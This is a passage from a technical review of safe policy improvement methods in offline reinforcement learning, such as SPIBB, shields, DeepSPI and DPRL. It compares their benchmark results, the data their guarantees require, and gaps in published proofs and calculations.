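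The result for mean performance is hard to reconcile with that of Nadjahi and colleagues, who found Basic RL among the best on average in Random MDPs with the same kind of extra goal. One possible cause is how each study treats actions that never occur in the data, which strongly affects Basic RL. The best setting of the reward penalty also differed greatly between the studies, which suggests that their code differed. Until someone runs and compares both versions of the code, we can't tell from Random MDPs whether caution raises mean performance when the baseline overlooks a better goal.

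### Telling the learner where the dangers are

All the methods so far protect only against doing worse than the baseline, which may itself be dangerous. Galesloot and colleagues added a *shield* in 2026. A shield is a filter that removes actions with too high a risk of ending in an unsafe state, whatever the baseline does. Shields usually require a reliable model of the dangers. This one uses the dataset, a list of unsafe states, a list of target states, and a map of which transitions are possible. The procedure has four steps:

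1. Put an interval around every estimated transition probability. Its half-width is √( log(2/δ_T) / 2N ), where N is the number of times the data contain the state-action pair and δ_T is the permitted failure probability divided by the number of possible transitions.
2. For every action in every state, compute the probability of reaching a target before any unsafe state. Assume the worst probabilities that the intervals allow, and the best possible choices after this action.
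3. Block the action unless this probability is above 1 − θ. The user chooses θ, which was 0.2 in three of the benchmarks and 0.01 in the fourth.
4. Remove the blocked actions from the baseline, share their probability equally among the remaining ones, and run SPIBB or DUIPI with this shielded baseline.

If every action in a state exceeds the risk limit, the shield allows the least risky action and any others with nearly the same risk.

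Galesloot and colleagues compared SPIBB and DUIPI with and without the shield in 1,000 runs on each of four benchmarks. They added five traps to Random MDPs and a large penalty for going over the waterfall to Wet Chicken, so scores on these two benchmarks are not comparable with the earlier ones. Frozen Lake is a slippery grid of 64 squares with holes in the ice. The largest benchmark is a simplified Pacman, in which the learner crosses a maze while two ghosts move at random. It has 117,649 states, one for each combination of the three positions.

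With little data, the shielded methods generally did better on both the average and the 1%-CVaR. The gains were larger for the 1%-CVaR and mostly disappeared with enough data. In Pacman, the worst 1% of shielded runs were better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. The 1%-CVaR is based on only ten runs here, so its exact value is uncertain, but such a large difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

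This improvement was measured under two conditions that favor the shielded methods. In all four benchmarks, every unsafe state carries a negative reward, so avoiding these states directly raises the return. The shielded methods also have a map and a list of unsafe states, which the other methods lack. In Random MDPs, there are about 800 possible transitions and the permitted failure probability is 0.1. With three observations of an action, the interval around each transition probability has a half-width of 1.27, which allows any value from 0 to 1. Reducing the half-width to 0.10 takes about 480 observations. On a small dataset, the shield therefore relies almost entirely on the map and the list.

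The results on Frozen Lake fit this explanation. With few episodes, neither the shielded nor the unshielded policies reached the goal. The shielded policies avoided the holes and had a return close to zero, while the unshielded policies sometimes fell in. The shield improved the average return by preventing these falls.

The shield has its own guarantee that, with high probability, every action it allows leaves a chance of more than 1 − θ of reaching a target safely, provided such an action exists in every state. That chance assumes the learner makes the best choices afterwards, and it ignores risks already taken. Suppose one action has a 10% chance of ending in a trap and otherwise leaves the learner where it is, while another leads safely to the target. With θ = 0.2, the shield allows the risky action because the learner can still succeed with probability 0.9. A policy that takes the risky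 action ten times before moving on has a 65% chance of ending in the trap.

Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge that safety and optimality may still conflict, because the shield can block an action with a high reward and a small risk. They did not see this conflict on their large datasets, where shielded methods came as close to optimal as unshielded ones. However, θ was hard to choose. As the dataset grows, the intervals shrink and more actions pass the test, including some fairly risky ones, so the shielded baseline got worse with more data on some benchmarks. The researchers picked a θ that worked well for small datasets and used it for all sizes.

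Other kinds of knowledge can also reduce the need for caution. In the 25-square grid, every move away from the edges has the same probabilities (0.75, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.10). A learner who knew that the probabilities were the same everywhere, but not their values, could pool the data from different squares, and few actions would remain uncertain. Engelen and colleagues added this kind of pooling to SPIBB in 2025, and also removed actions that cannot be part of an optimal policy whatever the unknown probabilities are. On four established benchmarks and a new one based on rock-paper-scissors, they report that these techniques together reduce the data needed for the same guarantee by several orders of magnitude. More precise estimates allow larger changes to the policy at the same level of risk, so such knowledge can improve both mean and worst-case performance.

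### Tuning with access to the true environment

The comparisons of 2019 and 2022 all used tuned settings. Laroche and colleagues tried 21 values of the reward penalty, from 0.0001 to 100, and ten values each for HCPI and the robust method, and judged each value by how well the resulting policies performed in the true environment. Scholl and colleagues ran a separate search for every method on each benchmark. A hospital with one dataset and no simulator cannot tune settings in either way. Engelen and colleagues see the habit of tuning as a sign that the theory requires sample sizes too large to use.

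Tuned results show what a method can achieve with the right setting. A user who has to guess the setting will usually do worse, and the gap grows with the method's sensitivity to it. On the grid, the reward penalty worked in such a narrow range that a user would need a lot of luck to find it. The tuned comparison therefore overstates how useful the penalty would be in practice, at least on that grid.

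SPIBB's threshold is easier to transfer between problems because it is a count of observations and doesn't depend on the size of the rewards. Scholl and colleagues found that thresholds of 10 for Random MDPs and 7 for Wet Chicken worked best. Their best penalties were 0.05 and 2, a factor of 40 apart. Most of that difference comes from the size of the rewards, since the optimal return is about 0.6 in the original Random MDPs and 43.1 in Wet Chicken. A user who knew the typical size of a return could correct for this, so the penalty may be less fragile than it appears from these values.

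Random MDPs also offers some protection against overfitting, because every run uses a new environment. A setting that works across thousands of these environments is not fitted to any single one, but it is still fitted to the generator, which gives them all 50 states and a single distant goal. A stricter test would choose the settings on one family of environments and report the results on a different family.

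### Artificial baselines

Laroche and colleagues derive the baselines in Random MDPs from the optimal policy. They first compute the true optimal value of every action and turn these values into probabilities that favor better actions. They choose the degree of randomness so that the return is halfway between the target and the optimum. Then they pick a state at random, move a probability of 0.1 from the best action to another one, and repeat this until the return drops to the target.

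In a baseline built this way, rare actions tend to be bad, which helps every method that avoids them. When a random policy collected the data on the grid, rare actions no longer tended to be worse, and both Π≤b-SPIBB and the reward penalty lost their advantage. In practice, an action may be rare because it is bad, but also because it is new, expensive or unfamiliar. A hospital that has just introduced an effective drug will have few records of it, so a count-based method will limit its use.

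Scholl and colleagues say they added the extra goal in their version of Random MDPs to counter the effects of using the optimal policy. It only partly counters them, because rare actions are still usually bad for reaching the original goal. The heuristic baseline in Wet Chicken is a better test in this respect, and restricting methods still had the best 1%-CVaR there.

These baselines also produce unusually informative data because they try every action from time to time. Scholl and colleagues added random actions to their Wet Chicken baseline for this reason. But many real procedures are nearly deterministic, which leaves SPIBB little room to improve on them.

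### Who ran the comparisons

Each study tested methods that its authors had developed. Romain Laroche and Rémi Tachet des Combes co-wrote both 2019 papers, so the early results for SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB do not come from independent groups. The 2022 study introduced the version of Soft-SPIBB that performed best in its family, and Steffen Udluft, who co-wrote the study, had earlier helped to develop DUIPI.

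The 2022 study still provides a partly independent check, because none of its authors had worked on SPIBB. It confirmed that restricting the policy protects the worst runs when data are scarce, but penalising methods had a higher mean than SPIBB in both benchmarks. The shielding study reused the 2022 code and compared each method only with its own shielded version, so it adds no evidence on whether SPIBB or DUIPI has a higher mean than Basic RL.

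## Neural networks, unknown baselines and repeated updates

In the small environments, the learner could count every state-action pair, knew the baseline's action probabilities and updated the policy only once. Larger problems often meet none of these conditions. Caution can still raise both average and worst-case performance in them, but there is less evidence for this, and the result depends more on the settings.

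### Counting states that never repeat

A helicopter's position and velocity are continuous, so exactly the same state almost never occurs twice. Nearly every count is then 0 or 1, and SPIBB, which copies the baseline wherever counts are low, would never change anything. *Pseudo-counts* get around this by giving partial credit for similar states. Laroche and colleagues define the pseudo-count of action a in state s as

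Ñ(s, a) = Σ max(0, 1 − d(s, sᵢ)),

where the sum runs over the recorded steps with action a, and d is the distance between s and the recorded state sᵢ. If the data contain the action at distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 2, the pseudo-count is 0.9 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.4.

This works only if nearby states behave alike, and the result depends heavily on what counts as nearby. *SPIBB-DQN*, a short companion paper by Laroche and Tachet des Combes, gives the weight as 1 − 5d, under which the same three observations add up to only 0.5. A threshold of eight observations is therefore a very different requirement under each formula. Both papers report the same experiments, so one formula is probably a misprint.

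### A learning target that copies the baseline

DQN (deep Q-network) trains a neural network to estimate the value Q(s, a) of every action. For each recorded step, with reward r and next state s′, it moves its estimate towards the target

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over all actions a′. This maximum passes overestimates back to earlier states, as Basic RL does. SPIBB-DQN instead uses the value of the best choice that the copying rule allows:

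r + γ Σ π_b(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′) + γ p max Q(s′, a′)

The sum covers only the uncertain actions, and the maximum covers only the well-observed ones. The factor p is the total probability that the baseline gives to the well-observed actions.

Suppose the next state is the earlier four-action example, with r = 0 and γ = 0.9. DQN's target is 0.9 × 3.0 = 2.7, which relies entirely on an action observed twice. SPIBB-DQN's target is 0.9 × (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.0 + 0.7 × 1.2), or about 1.12.

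Laroche and colleagues prove that in finite environments this target leads to the same values as Πb-SPIBB. They do not prove a safety theorem for the version that uses a neural network and pseudo-counts.

### The helicopter task

In the main test, a helicopter starts near one corner of a square and should leave it as close as possible to the opposite corner. It has nine actions, which combine forward, backward or no thrust along each of two axes. Leaving the square 0.25 from the target scores 0, and leaving within about 0.07 scores the maximum of 10. Missing by a wide margin or flying too fast scores −1. The baseline is a partly trained DQN policy with some randomness added.

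The researchers generated 20 datasets of each size (10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 transitions) and trained 15 policies on each dataset, which gives 300 runs for every combination of size and threshold.

| Method | Mean | 10%-CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| DQN (N∧ = 0) | Below the baseline | −1, the lowest possible |
| SPIBB-DQN, N∧ from 1 to 7 | Above the baseline | Not reliably above the baseline |
| SPIBB-DQN, N∧ of 8 or more | Above the baseline | Above the baseline |

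SPIBB-DQN can therefore improve both measures on this task, but the worst runs need a much higher threshold than the mean does. Someone who tuned the threshold on average performance alone could easily set it too low.

The 10%-CVaR averages the worst 30 runs. Each dataset is used for 15 runs, so all 30 could come from two unlucky datasets, and the figure is only a rough guide to how often bad data lead to bad policies. Results also vary greatly between datasets. DQN had a mean of 1.7 on one dataset of 10,000 transitions that Laroche and Tachet des Combes used for early tests, but a mean of −0.5 over 20 datasets of that size. Even on the favourable dataset, DQN learned very different policies from different random starting points, while SPIBB-DQN was stable with a threshold of 4 or more.

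The researchers also varied the noise in the helicopter's movements. With less noise, the baseline did better and was harder to improve on. SPIBB's protection against chance results was also less useful. With a lot of noise, no policy could aim well, but SPIBB-DQN still improved safely on the baseline.

They found a similar pattern on CartPole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright. To make the task harder, they replaced half of the actions with random ones. The baseline scored about 78 and SPIBB-DQN more than 90 without becoming unsafe, while DQN scored 33, with a 10%-CVaR of 13. On a third task, Pendulum, the improvements were marginal.

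### Uncertainty estimates from neural networks

Distance is a poor guide to similarity when the state is an image, because a few pixels can separate a safe position in a video game from a fatal one. Brandfonbrener, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2022), in *Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore train a group of networks to predict random outputs for the recorded states. The size and spread of the networks' errors give an uncertainty u(s) for each state, which should be higher for unfamiliar ones. The uncertainty of an action is then

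u(s, a) = u(s) / √β(a | s),

where β is a separate network's estimate of how often the data-collecting policy takes that action. The square root comes from the case where counts are available. If u(s) is c/√N(s) and β is N(s, a)/N(s), the formula gives c/√N(s, a), the usual error for a count.

Their method, deep-SPIBB, uses these uncertainty estimates in the Soft-SPIBB budget, which limits how far the new policy may depart from the data-collecting one. They compared it with a penalising method that subtracts the same estimates from the values. Two further methods use no uncertainty estimates. BCQ excludes actions that the data-collecting policy rarely takes, and CQL lowers the values of actions that are missing from the data.

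| Environment | Against the penalty | Against BCQ and CQL |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole (a few measurements) | Better | Much better |
| Catch (simple images) | Better, by a wide margin | About equal |
| Atari games (complex images) | Much better | Slightly better than BCQ, about equal to CQL |

On the Atari games, deep-SPIBB scored two to four times as much as imitation of the data, while the penalising method never matched imitation. Brandfonbrener and colleagues attribute this to how each method behaves when the uncertainty estimates are poor. A strong penalty drives the policy towards states whose uncertainty the networks have wrongly estimated as low, a weak penalty leaves it with the faults of Basic RL, and there may be no safe setting in between. Deep-SPIBB with a budget of zero imitates the data, however bad the estimates are.

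These results measure only average performance. The averages cover ten datasets per type for the two simple environments and three runs per Atari game, too few to measure rare failures. Deep-SPIBB's best version also has two budgets to tune, one for training and one for deployment, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody has a reliable way to tune them without access to the environment.

The uncertainty estimates may also have contributed little on complex images. In tests on the Atari game Seaquest, an estimate based only on how often each action occurs did better than one from a network trained on states and actions together. The state-dependent part of the network's estimate was either unimportant in that game or too inaccurate to help.

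### Estimating an unknown baseline

Deep-SPIBB never sees the true baseline, only an estimate of it. Anyone who works from hospital records has the same problem. Simão and colleagues study the consequences for safety. With a finite number of states, they estimate the baseline by the observed frequencies,

π̂_b(a | s) = N(s, a) / N(s),

and give every action the same probability in states that never occur in the data.

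Suppose an SPI method tolerates a loss of ζ and may fail with probability δ when it knows the baseline. With the estimate, Simão and colleagues prove a guarantee against the true baseline, with a failure probability of δ + 2δ′ and a tolerated loss of

ζ + (2R_max / (1 − γ)) × √( (3|S||A| + 4 log(1/δ′)) / 2N ).

Here N is the number of recorded episodes, and δ′ is the additional risk the user accepts for errors in the estimated baseline. Long episodes don't reduce the extra term, because the steps within an episode depend on one another. Raising SPIBB's threshold doesn't reduce it either. If it did, a user could take an empty dataset, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and obtain a guarantee relative to that policy.

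For a problem with 50 states, four actions, γ = 0.95, δ′ = 0.025 and 2,000 episodes, the extra term is about 16 R_max. In the Random MDPs benchmark, R_max is 1 and no return can exceed 1, so the guarantee is vacuous there. The proof also has a gap because it treats the estimated baseline as a policy that could have produced the data, although the estimate depends on those data. The argument that this dependence makes the errors smaller is only informal.

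Estimating the baseline did little harm in the experiments. In 250,000 runs on Random MDPs with a strong baseline, Simão and colleagues found that SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB both had slightly higher mean performance with the estimated baseline than with the true one. They suggest that random errors in the estimate can help, because the learned policy benefits where the estimate favours good actions and tends to avoid states where it favours bad ones. Another possible reason is that the estimate gives zero probability to actions never taken in a visited state, and such actions are usually bad in this benchmark.

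Small datasets still hurt the worst runs. With few episodes, SPIBB's 1%-quantile (the performance level that 99% of runs exceed) fell to about that of the estimated baseline, which was clearly below that of the true baseline. With around 100 episodes, it was close to what SPIBB achieved with the true baseline.

They also used the helicopter task again, this time with 1,000 datasets for each method. They estimated the baseline with a neural network trained to imitate the recorded actions.

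| | Mean, 3,000 transitions | 1%-quantile, 3,000 transitions | Mean, 10,000 transitions | 1%-quantile, 10,000 transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True baseline | 2.27 | 2.18 | 2.27 | 2.18 |
| Estimated baseline | 1.47 | 0.75 | 1.88 | 1.34 |
| SPIBB, true baseline | 2.85 | 1.90 | 3.34 | 2.39 |
| SPIBB, estimated baseline | 2.29 | 1.43 | 2.97 | 2.15 |
| Soft-SPIBB, true baseline | 2.99 | 2.31 | 3.54 | 2.82 |
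| Soft-SPIBB, estimated baseline | 2.48 | 1.71 | 3.30 | 2.47 |
| Reward penalty | 0.37 | −0.99 | 3.16 | 0.23 |
| Double DQN | −0.77 | −1.00 | 0.25 | −1.00 |

With 10,000 transitions, Soft-SPIBB improved on the true baseline in both the mean and the 1%-quantile without knowing that baseline. With 3,000, it still raised the mean, but its 1%-quantile dropped from 2.18 to 1.71. The mean alone can be misleading. On the larger datasets, the reward penalty had a higher mean than SPIBB with the estimated baseline, but its 1%-quantile was only 0.23.

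The penalty's mean of 3.16 also conflicts with the earlier helicopter tests. Laroche and Tachet des Combes tried penalties from 0.001 to 1,000 on datasets of 10,000 transitions, and every mean stayed far below the baseline. Simão and colleagues used a penalty of 1, within that range, so the pseudo-counts or some other part of the code must have differed. The earlier result is therefore weak evidence that penalties fail on this task.

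### Data from a different policy

The SPIBB theorem covers only data that the baseline produced. When Laroche and colleagues used a uniformly random policy to collect the data on their 25-square grid, both SPIBB methods stayed ahead of the other methods, but Πb-SPIBB now did slightly better than Π≤b-SPIBB, the variant that can drop uncertain actions.

In random data, a rare action is no more likely to be bad than a common one, so the variant can drop a useful action after a few unlucky results.

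HCPI, which reweights recorded episodes to evaluate a new policy, had more difficulty improving on the baseline. A random policy seldom produces episodes like those of a good policy, so a few episodes receive most of the weight. Basic RL, by contrast, became much safer. This may be partly because a random policy takes longer to reach the goal and so records more steps per episode. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of this extra data from the benefit of trying all actions equally often.

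### What caution costs over several rounds

Many organisations update a policy repeatedly. Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a series of rounds in which a fixed policy collects data and the learner may then change the policy. A bad policy does harm for a whole round and may also shrink the next dataset, for example if users leave a website. But Laroche and Tachet des Combes warn against being as conservative as one would be with a single dataset, because later rounds can supply data that the first one lacked.

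Suppose that in each round physicians see 100 patients in a certain state. They give the usual drug, worth 0.50, to 95 of them and an unusual one, worth 0.70, to the other five. By bad luck, the five results average 0.40. With a threshold of 10, the unusual drug counts as uncertain.

- Π≤b-SPIBB drops the unusual drug. The expected return falls from 0.51 to 0.50, which is a very small loss, but no further data on the drug arrive.
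- Πb-SPIBB keeps giving it to 5% of patients. If the next five results average 0.70, the drug has ten observations with an average of 0.55. SPIBB then gives it to everyone, and the expected return rises to 0.70.

Dropping the drug reduces performance by 0.01 per patient in the next round and by 0.20 per patient in every later round. An experiment with a single dataset measures only the first reduction, so the variant can look better than it would be over many rounds.

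Πb-SPIBB can make the same mistake once an action passes the threshold. It moves all the free probability to the well-observed action with the highest estimate, and the other well-observed actions stop producing data. Later results will correct an overestimate of the chosen action, but a dropped action that was underestimated keeps its wrong estimate and returns only if the chosen action's estimate falls below it.

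The loss becomes permanent if each round uses only the latest data and treats the latest policy as the new baseline. A dropped action then has no observations and a baseline probability of zero, which SPIBB copies in every later round, so the set of actions in use can only shrink. Keeping the old data or reserving a small probability for dropped actions avoids this, but the second option lowers the return whenever those actions are worse.

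### DeepSPI and continuous updates

*DEEP SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) presents DeepSPI, a method that applies safe policy improvement to online learning, where the policy changes while it interacts with the environment. Each new policy must perform nearly as well as the previous one, so the baseline changes with every update. DeepSPI also learns a *world model*, a neural network that compresses each observation into a simpler internal state and predicts the next state and reward.

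A world model can be inaccurate in regions that the current policy rarely visits, as the estimated model can in Basic RL. Compression adds another risk, which Delgrange and colleagues illustrate with a small maze. The learner enters an upper corridor with 80% probability and a lower one with 20% probability. In the last cell of either corridor, moving right gives a reward of 1. Moving up is worth about 5 in the upper corridor and about −45 in the lower one. If the network treats the two last cells as the same state, moving up appears to be worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 45 = −5, and the learner never finds the better policy.

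DeepSPI limits how much an update can change the probability of any action:

2 − C ≤ π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s) ≤ C,

where C is between 1 and 2. With C = 1.2, an action that has a probability of 0.10 can move to anything between 0.08 and 0.12. No action ever reaches zero, so every action continues to produce some data. Delgrange and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions and exact knowledge of each action's advantage, repeated updates of this form never lower the expected return and eventually reach the optimal one. The limit is the same for rare and common actions, whereas SPIBB's rule depends on the number of observations.

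When the learner relies on a world model, the theorem resembles SPIBB's. The real improvement is at least the improvement that the model predicts, minus

ζ = L × (E_R / γ + K E_P) × ( 1 / (1/D − γ) + 1 / (1 − γ) ).

L is the average length of an episode. E_R and E_P are the model's average errors in predicting rewards and next states, taken over the states that the current policy visits, so the model need not be accurate everywhere. K measures how strongly values depend on the internal state, and D is the largest factor by which any action's probability rises.

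In return, the theorem allows only very small updates, because D must be below 1/γ. With γ = 0.99, no probability may rise by more than about 1% of its current value. The bound is also loose. For 1,000-step episodes and a 0.5% rise, it multiplies the average reward error by about 300,000.

In practice, DeepSPI builds on PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard online method that removes the incentive to change any action's probability by more than a set factor. DeepSPI subtracts the world model's errors from each action's estimated advantage before PPO applies this limit. The limit then also covers changes to the network that compresses the observations. An earlier method, DeepMDP, trains the same kind of model but does not limit these changes.

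In the maze, PPO merged the last two cells and had a median return of about 4.8 over ten runs, while DeepSPI learned to tell them apart and had a median of about 8. Delgrange and colleagues also compared the methods on 57 Atari games, with eight runs per game. They made the games less predictable by repeating the previous action 30% of the time and varying the starting point. DeepSPI had better aggregate scores than both PPO and DeepMDP, and it predicted the next state more accurately than DeepMDP. DeepSPI took about 3.6 times as long to run as PPO.

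DreamSPI, the version that trains policies entirely on trajectories generated by the world model, did less well. It learned useful behaviour in several games, but its median score was below those of PPO and DeepMDP.

The Atari results are stronger evidence about performance than about safety. Delgrange and colleagues restricted the updates in the maze as the theorem requires, but used the default settings of a standard PPO implementation for the Atari games. PPO's limit also discourages large changes without strictly preventing them, so the theorem does not guarantee that those runs were safe. The aggregate scores do not show how often an update made the policy worse, or how bad the worst updates were.

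## How much data a guarantee needs

The safety theorem for SPIBB holds for any count threshold N∧, but at a low threshold its bound on the loss is larger than any loss that could occur. Experimenters nevertheless use low thresholds, mostly between 5 and 20 observations. In 2026, Galesloot and colleagues still set the threshold to 3 or 7 by hand, and they say that a tight guarantee needs a prohibitively large amount of data.

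### From the theorem to a sample size

Solving the theorem for the threshold gives

N∧ = 32 V_max² × log( 2 |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ ) / ( ζ² (1 − γ)² ).

The formula assumes a predicted gain of zero.

Wet Chicken, the task with a boat above a waterfall, has 25 states and 5 actions. Scholl and colleagues take V_max = 20, after shifting the values so that they centre on zero, and γ = 0.95. They tolerate a loss of ζ = 8, more than a quarter of the baseline's return, with δ = 0.05. The calculation has two parts:

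- 32 × 20² / (8² × 0.05²) = 80,000
- log(250 / 0.05) + 25 log 2 = 8.5 + 17.3 = 25.8

Their product is about 2.07 million observations for each state-action pair. Scholl and colleagues report 1,832,114, which is the result for δ = 0.95 instead of 0.05. Their printed formula also omits the square on V_max, although their calculation uses it.

Other thresholds give the following tolerated losses on the same task:

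| N∧ | Tolerated loss ζ |
|---|---|
| 7 (the tuned threshold) | 4,350 |
| 1,000 | 364 |
| 149,000 | 29.8 (the baseline's whole return) |
| 2.07 million | 8 |
| 132 million | 1 |

Rewards on the river are never negative, so no policy can lose more than the baseline's entire return. With fewer than about 149,000 observations, the theorem's limit on the loss is at least that large, so every policy already satisfies it.

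A predicted gain reduces the amount of data needed, but not by enough. The optimal policy earns about 13 more than the baseline. Even if the estimated model predicted that whole gain, guaranteeing a loss of no more than 8 would still take about 290,000 observations per pair.

The rarest actions need the most data. Scholl and colleagues used a baseline that acts at random 20% of the time, so an action it takes only at random has a probability of 4%. The data would need about 52 million visits to a state before SPIBB could raise that action's probability there.

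The sepsis problem falls much further short of the data it needs. With 750 states, 25 doses, returns between −100 and 100, and a tolerated loss of 2, the formula requires 17 billion observations of each dose in each state, but the records contain only about 250,000 decisions in total.

### A test with meaningful bounds

Scholl and colleagues repeated the Wet Chicken experiment with settings that give an informative bound. They left out SPIBB because it would have returned the baseline unless the dataset had far more than 10 million steps. The remaining algorithms were Adv-Soft-SPIBB, which limits changes to the policy in each state with a budget ε, and DUIPI, which lowers uncertain values by a multiple of their estimated standard deviation.

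For Adv-Soft-SPIBB, the tolerated loss is εG_max / (1 − γ), where ε is the budget. With G_max = 40, a tolerated loss of 8 requires a budget of 0.01. The best budget in the tuned experiments on this task was 1, a hundred times larger.

The small budget allows very little change. At δ = 0.01, the error of an action with N observations is about 4.5/√N. If two actions have equal counts, the most probability that the method can move from one to the other is:

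| Observations of each action | Largest shift in probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 |
| 810,000 | 1 |

These errors come from Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the number of observations and the range of possible returns. Scholl and colleagues also tried an inequality by Maurer and Pontil that accounts for how much the recorded returns vary. Suppose the returns after an action lie between 0 and 80 and have a standard deviation of 8. With 10,000 observations, Maurer and Pontil's inequality lowers the error from 0.045 to 0.014, so the same budget allows a change about three times as large. With 100 observations, it raises the error from 0.45 to 0.60, because it contains an extra term that matters when data are scarce.

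The baseline in this test had a return of 29.5. The first three result columns give the 1%-CVaR over 10,000 runs.

| Recorded steps | Adv-Soft-SPIBB, Hoeffding | Adv-Soft-SPIBB, Maurer–Pontil | DUIPI | DUIPI's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 26.5 |
| 50,000 | 30.1 | 30.3 | 29.7 | 28.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
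| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

With 5,000 steps, all three methods barely matched the baseline. With a million steps, or about 8,000 per state-action pair, Adv-Soft-SPIBB covered 19% of the distance from the baseline to the optimal return of 43.1 with Hoeffding's inequality and 43% with the other inequality. For both versions, the guaranteed return is 21.5 at every dataset size, only slightly more than the 20.7 a random policy earns.

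A stricter guarantee requires more data. When Scholl and colleagues halved the budget, which raised the bound to 25.5, the results for a million steps fell to 30.9 and 33.2. Since errors shrink with the square root of the count, halving the budget has about the same effect as discarding three quarters of the data. A higher confidence level needs much less additional data, because δ appears only inside a logarithm. Reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.001 lowered the results only to 31.9 and 34.9.

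DUIPI has by far the tightest bound. Up to 50,000 steps, it only reproduced the baseline without its random actions. From 500,000 steps, its bound was well above the baseline's return, and its policy did perform much better than the baseline. But the bound is approximate because DUIPI treats the effect of errors as linear, ignores correlations between them, and assumes that the values follow a normal distribution. The bound held in every run, but the runs covered only one small environment.

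### Splitting each transition into two-way steps

Two thirds of the logarithm in the Wet Chicken calculation comes from the term 2^|S|, and this share grows with the number of states. Wienhöft and colleagues replace the term by treating each transition as a series of steps, each with two possible outcomes.

Suppose 100 patients received a dose, and 60 then moved to a milder state, 30 stayed as they were and 10 got worse.

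1. Did the patient move to the milder state? The estimated probability is 60/100 = 0.6.
2. If not, did the patient stay in the same state? The estimate is 30/40 = 0.75.

The probability of staying the same is then 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3, as in the original estimated model. Each question after the first becomes an artificial state with one action, no reward and no discounting. Every policy therefore has the same return in both models. The artificial states exist only in the proof, so the SPIBB algorithm does not change.

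With two outcomes per step, 2^|S| becomes 2², or 4. In exchange, the number of states can rise to |S|²|A|. The new threshold is

N∧ = 32 V_max² × log( 8 |S|² |A|² / δ ) / ( ζ² (1 − γ)² ).

It grows with the logarithm of the number of states, whereas the original grows roughly in proportion to that number. For four actions, V_max = 1, γ = 0.95 and ζ = δ = 0.1, the two formulas give:

| States | Original theorem | Two-way steps |
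|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17 million | 15 million |
| 100 | 100 million | 21 million |
| 1,000 | 902 million | 27 million |
| 10,000 | 8.9 billion | 33 million |

Wienhöft and colleagues report that the data requirement for 100 states falls by a factor of about 10, but their formulas give 4.8. A second version replaces the general inequality with an exact calculation for two outcomes, based on the beta distribution, and reduces the requirement for 100 states to about 16 million. They acknowledge that such numbers are still infeasible in practice.

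The published proof may also have a gap, because it applies its inequality to the first question of each series and treats the later ones as steps that follow automatically. Errors in the later answers affect the predicted return too. In the example, only 40 patients contribute to the second answer, and in a long series the last answers may depend on very few observations. A proof that included these errors might need more data than the formula gives.

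Because the required sample sizes are so large, Wienhöft and colleagues tested their bounds indirectly. They chose a SPIBB threshold by hand, calculated the loss that the original theorem allows at that threshold, and found the lower thresholds at which their own bounds allow the same loss. They then ran SPIBB with each threshold on the 25-square grid, Wet Chicken and Resource Gathering, which has 376 states. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times.

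The lower thresholds let SPIBB improve on the baseline with less data. On the grid, the version based on the beta distribution started to improve with about half as much data as standard SPIBB. The formulas predict a reduction of about this size for 25 states and a larger one for Resource Gathering, where a threshold of 100 at δ = 0.1 would fall to about 7 with two-way steps.

However, the guarantee held constant in this comparison may be empty. On the grid, a threshold of 100 at δ = 0.1 gives an error term of about 56, although no return can exceed 1. The experiment shows that a lower threshold brings earlier improvements, but a user could also have achieved these by lowering the threshold by hand.

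### How a tighter bound raises the mean

With a lower threshold, SPIBB treats fewer state-action pairs as uncertain. It allows every policy it allowed before and some new ones, so the highest estimated return stays the same or rises. If the threshold is high enough for the estimates to be accurate, the true return usually rises too.

Suppose the data for the 100-state problem contain 30 million examples of an action that appears to be worth 0.05 more than the usual one. The original theorem requires 100 million, so SPIBB copies the baseline. With two-way steps, 21 million are enough and SPIBB can switch. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the standard error of an average over 30 million independent returns is at most 0.0001, so the switch is almost certainly correct. The user gains 0.05 in that state with the same ζ and δ in the guarantee.

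A tighter proof shows that the existing estimates were good enough for the guarantee, but it does not make them more accurate. At the thresholds people use in practice, the estimates are poor, and reducing N∧ from 10 to 5 makes harmful changes more likely regardless of the theorem.

### Counting only the well-observed pairs

Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, reduce the requirement further by promising less. Their method, Decision Points RL (DPRL), changes the policy only in states where at least one action has N∧ or more observations and an estimated value no lower than the baseline's. In all other states, it returns the instruction to defer to whoever is making the decisions now. The new policy's loss is at most

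( V_max / (1 − γ) ) × √( log( C / δ ) / N∧ ),

where C is the number of state-action pairs with at least N∧ observations. The size of the state space matters only through C.

For the problem with 100 states and four actions, this gives a threshold of about 330,000 if all 400 pairs are well observed, compared with 21 million for the two-way steps. Much of the reduction comes from comparing recorded returns directly, without limiting the error in every transition probability. Adv-Soft-SPIBB does the same, and both methods can miss changes that help only when made together.

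DPRL does not require the baseline's action probabilities either. Sharma and colleagues found that, on a grid of 100 squares, SPIBB's worst runs became clearly worse when it had to estimate those probabilities from the data. They simulated a careless expert who acts optimally in most states but takes the worst action 90% of the time in a few. Raising DPRL's threshold in this environment lowered its mean performance but improved safety.

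They also applied a version for continuous states to records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. With a threshold of 50, it left the decision to the physicians more than 95% of the time. It was the only method tested with a higher estimated value than the physicians' policy, though only a trial could check that estimate. A physician could at least review its recommendations easily, because there would be so few of them.

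A threshold of 50 is still far too low for a useful guarantee. With γ = 0.95, δ = 0.05 and 100 well-observed state-action pairs, the bound for discrete states allows a loss of nearly eight times the largest possible return.

### Environments made of separate parts

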